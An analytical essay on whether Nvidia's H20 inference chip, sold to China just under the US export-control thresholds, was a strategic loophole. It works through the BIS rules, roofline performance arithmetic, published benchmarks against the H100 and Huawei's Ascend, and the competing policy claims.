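# The H20 loophole argument: do inference chips sold to China matter strategically?

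## What is the H20, and why was it called a loophole?

The H20 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the American company Nvidia designed for sale in China. Nvidia introduced it in early 2024, a few months after the US government tightened its export controls on AI chips, and kept it just within the new limits. Chinese companies could therefore buy it without an American licence until April 2025, when the US began to require one. The H20 is slow at arithmetic for its generation, but its memory is larger and faster than that of the H100, a much more powerful Nvidia chip that the US had barred from China. Critics of the policy argued that this combination made the H20 weak for building AI models but strong for running them. They called its unlicensed sale a loophole because, they argued, running models had become too important to leave outside the rules.

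### Training, inference and memory

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the parameters. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. The output comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 of September 2024 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, so they produce many more tokens per question than earlier models did and need more inference.

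How well a chip does either job depends largely on its computing speed and its memory bandwidth. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) per second. One TFLOPS is a trillion of these per second, and modern AI chips reach hundreds or thousands of TFLOPS. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its processors. AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, were making HBM for the world market when the H20 came out.

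Training mostly needs computing speed. The text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once and do a lot of arithmetic with each parameter it fetches from memory. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must fetch the parameters again, along with a stored record of the earlier text. The processors spend much of their time waiting for this data, so extra memory bandwidth helps more than extra computing speed. In *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Venkat Somala estimated that chips typically reach only about 10% of their rated computing speed while generating tokens, compared with 30% to 50% in training.

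### How the rules measured a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, issued its first broad limits on AI chips in October 2022. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it reached two thresholds together:

- a processing score of 4,800 or more, which BIS calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation;
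- a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips, "other than volatile memories".

BIS considered data moving in and out of the chip from the start. It counted the links that join many processors into one large machine but expressly excluded the link to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power and includes HBM.

Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, Nvidia could escape the rule by weakening only one property. It sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. BIS closed that route a year later. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency dropped the transfer rate from the test for AI chips and relied on two measures, which it called total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

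TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because chipmakers' datasheets count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the datasheet speed times the number of bits, and if a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the processors. BIS added density because buyers could otherwise combine small chips to equal a restricted one.

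The thresholds formed two tiers. Data-centre chips in the upper tier needed a licence for China. A chip was in this tier if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For data-centre chips in the lower tier, an exporter could notify BIS, wait 25 days and ship if the government did not object. A chip was in this tier if it had a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The rule required neither a licence nor a notice for chips below both tiers.

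The H20's specifications put it there. Its speed is 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and both figures give the same score:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

That is 32 points, or 1.3%, under the 2,400 line. For the density, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reported that the chip uses the H100's die, and the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts that die at 814 square millimetres:

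2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

This is about 9% below the 3.2 threshold. If Nvidia had achieved the same computing speed with a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached 3.2 and the H20 would have fallen into the lower tier.

The same calculation for the H100 uses half the speed on Nvidia's datasheet. The datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and BIS counts speed without it. At about 990 TFLOPS, the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4, each more than three times the upper limit.

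Neither of the 2023 measures includes memory. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025 that Nvidia had "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled". Nvidia gave the H20 six stacks of HBM, compared with five in the H100. It also kept fast links to other chips, at 900 gigabytes per second, because the 2023 test no longer counted them.

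| Chip | Computing speed at 16 bits, without sparsity (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 990 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 990 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750–800 | 128 | 3.2 |

The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's computing speed but about a fifth more memory and bandwidth. The H200, a later version of the H100 with better memory, beats the H20 on all three measures. The comparison with Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best AI chip sold by a Chinese company in 2025, is less one-sided than critics sometimes implied. The Ascend has about five times the H20's computing speed and more memory, while the H20 has 25% more bandwidth. However, McGuire noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Ascend approaches the H100's specifications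 but falls well short of the H100 in actual use.

### Memory sold alone and memory sold inside a chip

In December 2024 the government began to control memory bandwidth, but the new rule did not affect the H20 because it covered only HBM sold as a separate part. BIS (2024) required a licence to sell such HBM to China if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, as every HBM stack then in production did. BIS explained that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that HBM was "critical to both AI training and inference at scale".

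The control did not extend to HBM packaged with a processor if the product's main function was processing. BIS considered the existing limits on TPP and performance density sufficient for those products. Critics thought it inconsistent that a Chinese cloud company could still buy six stacks of HBM attached to an H20 when a Chinese chipmaker could no longer buy one stack on its own.

BIS had a reason for the distinction. Loose HBM would let Huawei build chips of whatever speed it could manage, whereas the memory in an H20 stays with a slow processor. Even the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 banned, pointed out that nobody can take HBM out of a finished chip and reuse it in another. The two rules are reasonably consistent if the goal is to hold back Chinese chipmaking and the training of large models. They are inconsistent if the goal includes limiting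 inference, and BIS had cited inference when it explained why HBM mattered. IFP proposed that BIS either control any data-centre chip that contains the restricted kind of HBM or add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density.

### Where the argument came from

The word "loophole" was used about the H20 before the chip went on sale. On 9 November 2023, about two weeks after BIS's second rule appeared in the Federal Register, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published the chip's specifications in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that they had thought the government had closed every conceivable loophole, but that Nvidia had still found a way through, "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". They also wrote that the H20, one of the new chips, was over 20% faster than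 the H100 at inference with large language models. The post, whose readers were largely investors, went on to revise a forecast of Nvidia's revenue and did not argue for a ban, at least in its opening.

Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, made that case to the White House on 6 March 2025 in response to a government request for ideas on AI policy. Its proposals for tighter export controls included a short item on the H20. Anthropic conceded that the chip trails the H100 in initial training but argued that it excels at generating text, which had become part of training too. In reinforcement learning, a method behind the newer models, a model writes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters towards the better ones. Writing the attempts can be most of the work. Anthropic wrote that the administration had an opportunity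 to "close this loophole". The item gave no performance figures, and Anthropic, as a competitor of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, stood to gain from a stricter rule.

Somala's essay appeared a day later and supplied much of the missing reasoning, under a heading that used the phrase "The H20 Loophole". He described three ways in which inference feeds AI progress. Reasoning models give better answers when they write more, and their output can serve as training data for the next model. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and code, run more or less continuously. Automated researchers, if they work, could test more ideas in parallel the more inference they have. IFP added a detailed policy proposal in April. Put together, the argument makes four claims:

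1. The export rules limited computing speed and set no limit on memory bandwidth.
2. High memory bandwidth makes the H20 good at inference in spite of its slow arithmetic.
3. Inference now drives AI power, through reasoning models, agents and the production of training data.
4. China could not get the same capacity elsewhere.

The text of the rules and the arithmetic above support the claim about the missing limit. The claim about inference performance had less evidence behind it than its repetition suggested. IFP's 20% figure came from the SemiAnalysis post, which predates mass production of the chip, and it is close to the 19% difference between the two chips' bandwidths (4.0 ÷ 3.35 = 1.19).

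The critics did not quite agree about Chinese alternatives. IFP argued that Huawei's 910C reached only about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei might have enough stockpiled parts to make around one million 910Cs. Somala also wanted a ban, but he counted Huawei's chips and China's stocks of older Nvidia chips as real inference capacity, and expected that capacity to keep growing regardless of US policy on the newest hardware.

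Nvidia sold the H20 openly, and the rule as written required no licence, so the sales did not evade that rule in law, although the critics' word "loophole" suggests they did. However, a separate provision restricted chips bound for Chinese supercomputers, and IFP argued that some H20 orders probably fell under it. It is harder to say whether Nvidia defeated the rule's purpose. BIS wrote in 2023 that it wanted to restrict chips useful for training advanced AI with military applications, and the H20 is a poor choice for such training. But the same document also listed deploying such models, which means running inference, among the dangers.

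## How good is the H20 at running reasoning models?

The claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference holds when a chip serves one or a few users at a time. Companies with many users usually process dozens or hundreds of requests together, and the more requests they combine, the more the H20's slow arithmetic limits its speed. In published tests on DeepSeek's models, an H20 produced between a quarter and two fifths of the output of an H100 or H800. However, the H20 does relatively better when texts are long, as they are with reasoning models.

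### Prefill, decoding and batches

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it rereads the KV cache, which stores the numbers (keys and values) that the model uses to refer back to earlier tokens. The cache grows with every token of prompt and answer, so the chip has a lot of data to reread during a long chain of reasoning.

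Operators save work by decoding many answers together. The number of requests a chip handles at once is the batch size. With a batch size of 64, the chip fetches the model's parameters once and produces 64 tokens, one for each request. It must still fetch a separate KV cache for each request, because each has its own text. Larger batches make each token cheaper, but each user waits longer for the next token.

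### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the speed of a chip with a rule called the roofline model. Each step involves moving data and doing arithmetic, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per step = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ computing speed)

The rule assumes that the chip does both at once and reaches its rated speed in each, so it gives an upper limit on performance. A task is memory-bound if moving the data takes longer, and compute-bound if the arithmetic does. The crossover between the two is the computing speed divided by the bandwidth. In 16-bit arithmetic:

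H20: 148 TFLOPS ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 37 FLOP per byte

H100: 989 TFLOPS ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 295 FLOP per byte

A task that needs fewer than 37 operations per byte fetched is memory-bound on both chips, and the H20 runs it 19% faster. The H100 is faster above about 44 operations per byte (148 ÷ 3.35). Above 295, the task is compute-bound on both chips and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

Decoding for a single user needs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Prefill needs about a thousand, because the chip uses each parameter for every token of the prompt. Liu (2026) calculated in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that 16 H20s running at half their rated speed would take at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,000-token prompt for a DeepSeek model. Sixteen H100s would take about 38 milliseconds. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for prefill,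 and the claim about its inference speed can only apply to decoding.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are calculations, not measurements. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored and run in 8-bit form, so that it occupies 70 GB. With one user, the chip must fetch all 70 GB for each token:

H20: 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 milliseconds, or 57 tokens per second

H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds, or 48 tokens per second

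The arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. The H20 is ahead by 19%, which is almost certainly where the 20% figure comes from.

If 256 users send short requests and we ignore the KV cache, the chip still fetches 70 GB per step but does 256 times as much arithmetic. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so a step takes about 36 trillion operations. The H20, at 296 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, needs 121 milliseconds to do them. The H100 needs 18 milliseconds, which is less than the time it spends fetching the parameters. In total, the H20 writes about 2,100 tokens per second and the H100 about 12,200. For this model, the H20 becomes compute-bound at 37 requests and the H100 at 295.

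Long texts change the result again. Attention, the part of a model that refers back to earlier text, has many parallel units called heads. In grouped-query attention, a common design, several heads share one set of keys and values. If the model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads in 8 groups, and each key and value contains 128 numbers, the KV cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for 8,000 tokens. With 256 such requests, the caches and parameters total about 406 GB, so the model needs an eight-chip server. The H20 server takes 12.7 milliseconds to fetch this data and 17.4 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The H100 server takes 15.1 milliseconds to fetch the data but only 2.6 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

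| Requests at once | Length of each text | Chips | H20 (tokens/s) | H100 (tokens/s) | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 1 | 57 | 48 | 1.19 |
| 256 | short | 1 | 2,100 | 12,200 | 0.17 |
| 256 | 8,000 tokens | 8 | 14,700 | 16,900 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 32,000 tokens | 8 | 4,300 | 3,600 | 1.19 |

With 256 texts of 8,000 tokens, the two servers are roughly level, but only if the chips fetch data and calculate at the same time without any delay. Liu recommends also calculating the speeds with no overlap, by adding the fetching and calculating times together. The H20 server then drops to about 8,500 tokens per second and the H100 server to about 14,400. The H20 has its full lead in the last row, where the texts are long and the batch is small. This case is closest to a reasoning model working through hard problems for a limited number of users.

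Simulations of a different chip support the same conclusion. *SPAD* (2025) proposed a decoding chip with less computing power than the H100 and found that it would keep 97% of the H100's decoding speed on average but could fall behind at batch sizes of 256 or more.

Somala wrote that the H20 was 20% faster "at low batch sizes", but a month later IFP applied the 20% figure to inference without any condition. Somala also wrote that the H20's delay between tokens was 25% lower, which is more than the bandwidth can explain, since 17.5 milliseconds is only 16% less than 20.9.

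### Why DeepSeek's models suit the H20 less well

DeepSeek's models use a design called multi-head latent attention (MLA). The chip stores one compressed set of numbers per token, which all the heads share, instead of separate keys and values for each head or group. MLA shrinks the KV cache by more than 90% compared with attention in which every head has its own keys and values. A smaller cache helps any chip, but it helps the H20 less than the H100, because the H20 beats the H100 at reading large caches.

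MLA also adds arithmetic, because every head works with the larger shared set. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) compares MLA with grouped-query attention with 8 groups in a model with DeepSeek's 128 heads. MLA needs 4.25 times as much arithmetic and reads about 3.6 times less data, so the chip does about 15 times as many operations per byte.

Meng and Pan (2026) measured the effect in *GQLA*. They built a form of attention that a chip can run in either a compressed form, like MLA, or a grouped form, with the same result. The compressed form needs about 242 operations per byte and the grouped form 16. They ran both on an H800 and on the H20-3e, a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. The H20-3e's crossover is 31 operations per byte. They tested only attention, in 16-bit arithmetic, with 128 requests of 8,192 tokens each.

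| Form of attention | H20-3e (thousand tokens/s) | H800 (thousand tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 100.6 | 74.7 |
| Compressed, as in MLA | 47.4 | 261.3 |

The H20-3e was 35% faster than the H800 with the grouped form of attention, but the H800 was more than five times as fast with the compressed form. That lead narrowed to 3.3 times when Meng and Pan gave each chip only an eighth of the attention heads, as in a server that splits the model across eight chips.

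One feature of DeepSeek's design outside attention favours the H20. The models are mixtures of experts. In most layers, each token passes through only 8 of 256 small networks, called experts. Different tokens use different experts, so a batch of 64 requires the chips to fetch about 87% of them from memory. Yet the arithmetic for each token involves only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Liu calculated that a group of 16 H20s, with texts of 8,000 tokens, would become compute-bound only at about 225 requests. In one common layout, the memory would be full at 70. MLA therefore weakens the H20's advantage mostly at large batches, because at small ones even DeepSeek's models are memory-bound on the H20.

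Chinese engineers have also found ways to adapt the software to the chip. In *FlashMLA-ETAP*, Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on a server that splits DeepSeek-R1's 128 attention heads across eight H20s. Each chip has 16 heads, but its matrix instruction works on blocks of at least 64 rows, so three quarters of each block was padding. They rearranged the multiplication so that the long text filled the blocks instead. With 16 requests of about 64,000 tokens, attention speed rose from 32 to 89 TFLOPS, out of a possible 148.

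Meng and Pan converted a DeepSeek model so it could use the grouped form. This raised output on eight H20-3e chips by 22% to 35% over the compressed form. The conversion hardly changed the model's average score on eight tests, but it made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### What H20 servers achieve in practice

The most detailed measurements come from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s at very large scale. In *Together with SGLang*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) served DeepSeek-R1 with SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. They used 4,096-token prompts and ran prefill and decoding on separate servers. An eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 5,700 output tokens per second in decoding.

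Each chip's output was higher when users waited longer for each token. With 12 requests per chip and a limit of 30 milliseconds per token, each chip generated 423 tokens per second. With 32 requests and a limit of 50 milliseconds, it generated 675. Increasing the number of requests by another 50%, to 48, raised output by only 6%. Zhang and colleagues explain that large batches make the H20 compute-bound, and that communication between chips also reaches its limit.

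Other teams published results for the same family of models on faster chips. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the SGLang team reported 22,300 output tokens per second for a server with eight H100s. The team reported a higher speed per chip for Nvidia's newer GB200 in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Huawei's chip and cites DeepSeek's own figure for the H800.

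| Chip | Output per chip (tokens/s) | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 675 | 4,096-token prompts, under 50 ms per token | Zhang and colleagues |
| H800 | 1,850 | average of DeepSeek's own service | Zuo and colleagues |
| Ascend 910C | 1,943 | about 4,000 tokens in the cache, under 50 ms per token | Zuo and colleagues |
| H100 | about 2,800 | 2,000-token prompts | LMSYS |
| GB200 | 7,583 | 2,000-token prompts | LMSYS |

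These tests differed in more than the chip. The H100 and GB200 tests used shorter prompts, and the H800 test used groups of 144 chips where Ant used 16, which left each chip with fewer experts to fetch. However, when Zhang and colleagues doubled the group to 32 chips, output at 32 requests per chip fell from 675 to 585, so small groups probably do not explain the H20's lower output. The H800 produced 2.7 times as much as the H20, and the H100 about 4 times as much. Gaps that large are hard to reconcile with a general 20% lead for the H20.

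The H20 does much better with a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) reported tests of a newer DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Eight H20s with 141 GB of memory each generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user, against 383.7 on Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak computing speed (comparing its 4-bit arithmetic with the H20's 8-bit arithmetic).

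Much of the H20's speed in that test came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. The method uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle while the chip fetches data. On a pair of H20 servers, it raised one user's speed from 38 tokens per second to between 148 and 174. With 32 requests per chip, each H20 generated about 700 to 760 tokens per second on short prompts. LMSYS reported no B300 result for large batches, where the difference in computing speed would matter most.

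### Is the H20 twice as fast as Huawei's chip?

According to IFP, the H20 reaches 120% of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60%. If those figures are right, the H20 is twice as fast as the Ascend at inference. IFP did not publish that ratio, but it called the H20 "far more powerful at inference" than any non-American chip on sale in China.

The division is valid only if both figures describe the same kind of workload. The 20% figure applies to small batches. Somala traced the 60% figure to DeepSeek's optimisation work, and neither he nor IFP gave a batch size for it.

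Judging by the specifications, the H20 is at best 25% faster than the Ascend, not twice as fast, unless Huawei's software makes much poorer use of the hardware. In the worked example, the Ascend's 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth would let it generate about 46 tokens per second for one user, against the H20's 57. The Ascend's 8-bit computing speed is about 1,500 TFLOPS, calculated from the efficiency ratios of Zuo and colleagues, so with 256 short requests it would generate about 10,700 tokens per second, against the H20's 2,100.

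In the published tests, the Ascend generated 2.9 times as many tokens per second as the H20 under the same 50-millisecond limit, and it was 3.2 times as fast in prefill. Even with a 15-millisecond limit, it generated 538 tokens per second, more than the H20 did with a limit of 30. Most of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which sells the system. The tested chips were also part of a machine that connects 384 Ascends through an unusually fast network, so ordinary Ascend servers might be slower. The paper appeared in June 2025, two months after IFP's proposal. Still, it is strong evidence against the view that the H20 was far better than Chinese chips at serving DeepSeek's models to many users.

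### Training on the H20

Training is compute-bound on both chips, so the H100's full 6.7-fold advantage applies. A company can make up for this by using more H20s, but that takes more electricity, space and networking. IFP noted that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. About 13,700 H20s would have the same total computing speed. Reinforcement learning suits the H20 better, because generating the model's attempts at problems is inference, but the step that adjusts the parameters is ordinary training.

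IFP argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already trained a large model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20s. The training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP calculated that this would have taken four to nine months on about 2,700 H20s, the most a company could put in one place without the cluster counting as a "supercomputer" under the export rules. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size much faster, so IFP concluded that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

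The calculation is sound. At full rated speed, 2,700 H20s would need about 100 days, or roughly 7 to 11 months at the 30% to 50% of that speed typical of training. The evidence that Tencent used H20s for the main training is weaker. IFP relied on a mention of the chip in a Tencent code repository and on an outside analysis of the training. As IFP acknowledged, the repository's instructions cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adjusting an existing model. They show that Tencent considered the H20 suitable for fine-tuning, but not that it trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s from the start.

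## Would more inference chips have given China a strategic advantage?

More H20s would mainly have let Chinese companies serve more users and run more AI agents. They would have helped less with building better models. The size of the advantage depends on how many chips Huawei could have supplied instead. American officials put Huawei's output for 2025 at about 200,000 chips, but later estimates are several times higher.

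### What extra inference is good for

Longer reasoning produces better answers, as o1 and R1 showed, but a company needs only one server to run a model longer on a single question. A shortage of chips limits how many people can use such a model at once and makes each answer more expensive.

Inference also helps build new models, through reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). IFP called inference chips critical to frontier models partly for this reason. Tim Fist, who wrote IFP's proposal with Tao Burga and Arushi Gupta, described a smaller role for them in an interview a month later. According to TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025), a summary of that interview, he estimated that about 80% of computing went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from existing text. The other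 20% went to later stages such as reinforcement learning, and he expected that share to grow. If he was right, the H20 suited at most about a fifth of the computing used to build a model in early 2025.

IFP cited two larger figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2024 that inference made up 40% of the use of the company's chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. Investment analysts expected inference to take 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026. Both figures include routine use by customers, so they reflect how much AI companies deploy their models and are little help in estimating how much inference goes into developing new ones.

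Agents are harder to assess because their value depends on how much useful work they do. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimated that the US has about nine times China's AI computing capacity and could run roughly nine times as many agents. Research gains less from extra computing because it is hard to split into parallel parts. Parrack estimated that an American lab with 3.5 times the computing capacity of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same rule, a Chinese lab that doubled its capacity could run twice as many agents but do research only about 40% faster.

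These models are rough, but the record so far is consistent with them. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs led Chinese ones by six to nine months and had about seven times as much computing capacity. Chinese labs can narrow that lead by copying methods or training on the output of American models, but neither gives them more capacity to serve users. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* likewise argued that the threat lay in deployment, and not necessarily in more advanced models.

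Chinese AI companies depend less on the H20 to serve users abroad than critics assumed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, attributed the worldwide spread of Chinese models to permissive licences, low prices and collaboration among developers. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, which requires no chips in China. A paid service does need chips, but they can be outside China. Heim told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was building many clusters in Malaysia, where it could use whatever chips it wanted.

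The evidence on military use is thinner. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a Washington advocacy group, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 July 2025. Many of its 20 signatories were former national security officials, such as the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, but they also included an investor, think tank staff and Fist himself. The signatories wrote that they "fully expect" China's army to use the H20 and the models it supports. They cited a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly helped Chinese military and intelligence operations. That statement is evidence of DeepSeek's cooperation, but the signatories gave no example of military work that a lack of inference chips had held up. An army that can take priority over commercial users would probably be the last to feel a shortage.

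### How much would the H20 have added?

Chinese companies wanted more chips. By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was not his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Researchers at Brookings, a think tank, said that limited capital as well as export controls held companies back, particularly startups. More exports would have eased the chip shortage but not the lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

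IFP assumed a price of $12,000 per chip and concluded that the $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s, more than doubling China's stock. It called the order over six times the size of Colossus, the largest AI cluster at the time, which had 200,000 chips. But Colossus used H100s, as IFP noted in a footnote. The 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s in computing speed, the same as one Colossus, and about 1.6 million H100s in memory bandwidth, or eight times Colossus.

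IFP also argued that the order would leave fewer chips for American buyers. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every H20 took up manufacturing capacity that could have produced an H100 or a newer chip. The open letter repeated this point and added that Nvidia's latest chips had sold out until late 2025, though its source for that was from October 2024. The argument is sound for chips that Nvidia had yet to make. It may be stronger than IFP put it, because the H20 uses the same die as the H100, so the US would give up about seven times as much computing speed as China gained. The argument does not apply to finished H20s. Nvidia was reportedly left with $5.5 billion in unsold stock when the government blocked the sales, and American companies had little use for a chip with so little computing speed.

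Anthropic put more weight on memory bandwidth in its July 2025 response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It argued that bandwidth limits how much computing a model can use during inference, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. But bandwidth often stops being the limit with large batches, and the H20 had only 25% more of it than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Anthropic's more important argument was that Huawei had trouble making enough chips, so the H20 would "compensate for China's otherwise major shortage of AI chips".

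Heim told ChinaTalk, "I think the quantity argument is way more important." Trump administration officials had testified that Huawei would make about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and forecasts suggested that Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, five times as many. Heim said the debate would be very different if Nvidia were selling only a few thousand H20s, or even 200,000. Fist also thought that a larger number of chips could make up for each one being somewhat weaker, and he wanted the US to restrict both China's chip imports and Huawei's production.

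However, Huawei seems to have sold far more chips than the officials expected. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports a count by the research group Epoch AI of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs sold by the end of March 2026. In April 2025, IFP described the 910C as about to reach the market, so most of those sales probably came within the following year. The officials may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which could explain part of the difference.

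The table compares a million H20s with both figures for the 910C. The last row multiplies the number of chips by the speeds that Ant Group and Huawei measured when serving DeepSeek-R1 in large batches.

| Measure | 1 million H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 907,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed at 16 bits (million TFLOPS) | 148 | 150–160 | 680–726 |
| Memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 4.0 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
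| Output in large batches (million tokens/s) | 675 | 389 | 1,762 |

If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, a million H20s would have multiplied China's supply of memory bandwidth and added 1.7 times the large-batch output of Huawei's chips. Compared with 907,000 Ascends, the H20s would still have more total bandwidth but less than two fifths of the output. The 907,000 figure covers more than one year, and a million extra chips would be useful in either case. But Heim's five-to-one comparison probably overstated how much China depended on the H20.

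### Did the H20 turn years into weeks?

Jack Clark (2025), co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, made the most sweeping claim. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to a House committee in September 2025, he called the H20 "the crucial missing link". He wrote that it gave Chinese developers the processing power to train and deploy state-of-the-art models "in weeks rather than years". He gave no source for this.

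With enough H20s, a developer could train a large model within weeks. If each chip reached 40% of its rated speed, about 24,000 H20s could train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in four weeks. That is less than 2% of the chips on order. A model that needed ten times as much computation would take about 240,000 chips to train in the same time.

The comparison with years is wrong. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on H800s in less than two months. On paper, fewer than 5,000 Ascend 910Cs match the computing speed of 24,000 H20s, although Huawei's software makes that speed hard to use. Clark cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. These reports are good evidence that Nvidia's chips are easier to train on, but the delay had lasted months, not years, when he wrote. The delay also has little to do with memory bandwidth.

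Clark's claim that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference added no new evidence either, because he took it from ARI, whose open letter relied on IFP.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

By August 2025, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Huawei's Ascend chips compared favourably with the ones Nvidia sold in China. Critics of the H20 sales replied that Huawei could not make enough of them. According to IFP, Huawei relied on more than two million dies that it had bought from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail when Huawei joins the dies and memory during packaging.

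Memory was the other limit. Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of HBM before the controls of December 2024. Heim said in August 2025 that China could not yet produce HBM3, the generation used in the H20, beyond reported trial runs. He also said that smugglers were bringing some in. He thought China would gain more from HBM than from H20s, because HBM would improve its own chips.

These limits slowed Huawei but did not stop it. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei must have found memory for them, whether from stockpiles, smugglers or Chinese factories. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100. If all 1.5 million were Ascend 950s, together they would have almost four times the computing speed of the $16 billion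 H20 order. Even so, Somala and Bye put Huawei's total output of computing power at about 1/25 of Nvidia's and expected Huawei to remain roughly four years behind until 2030.

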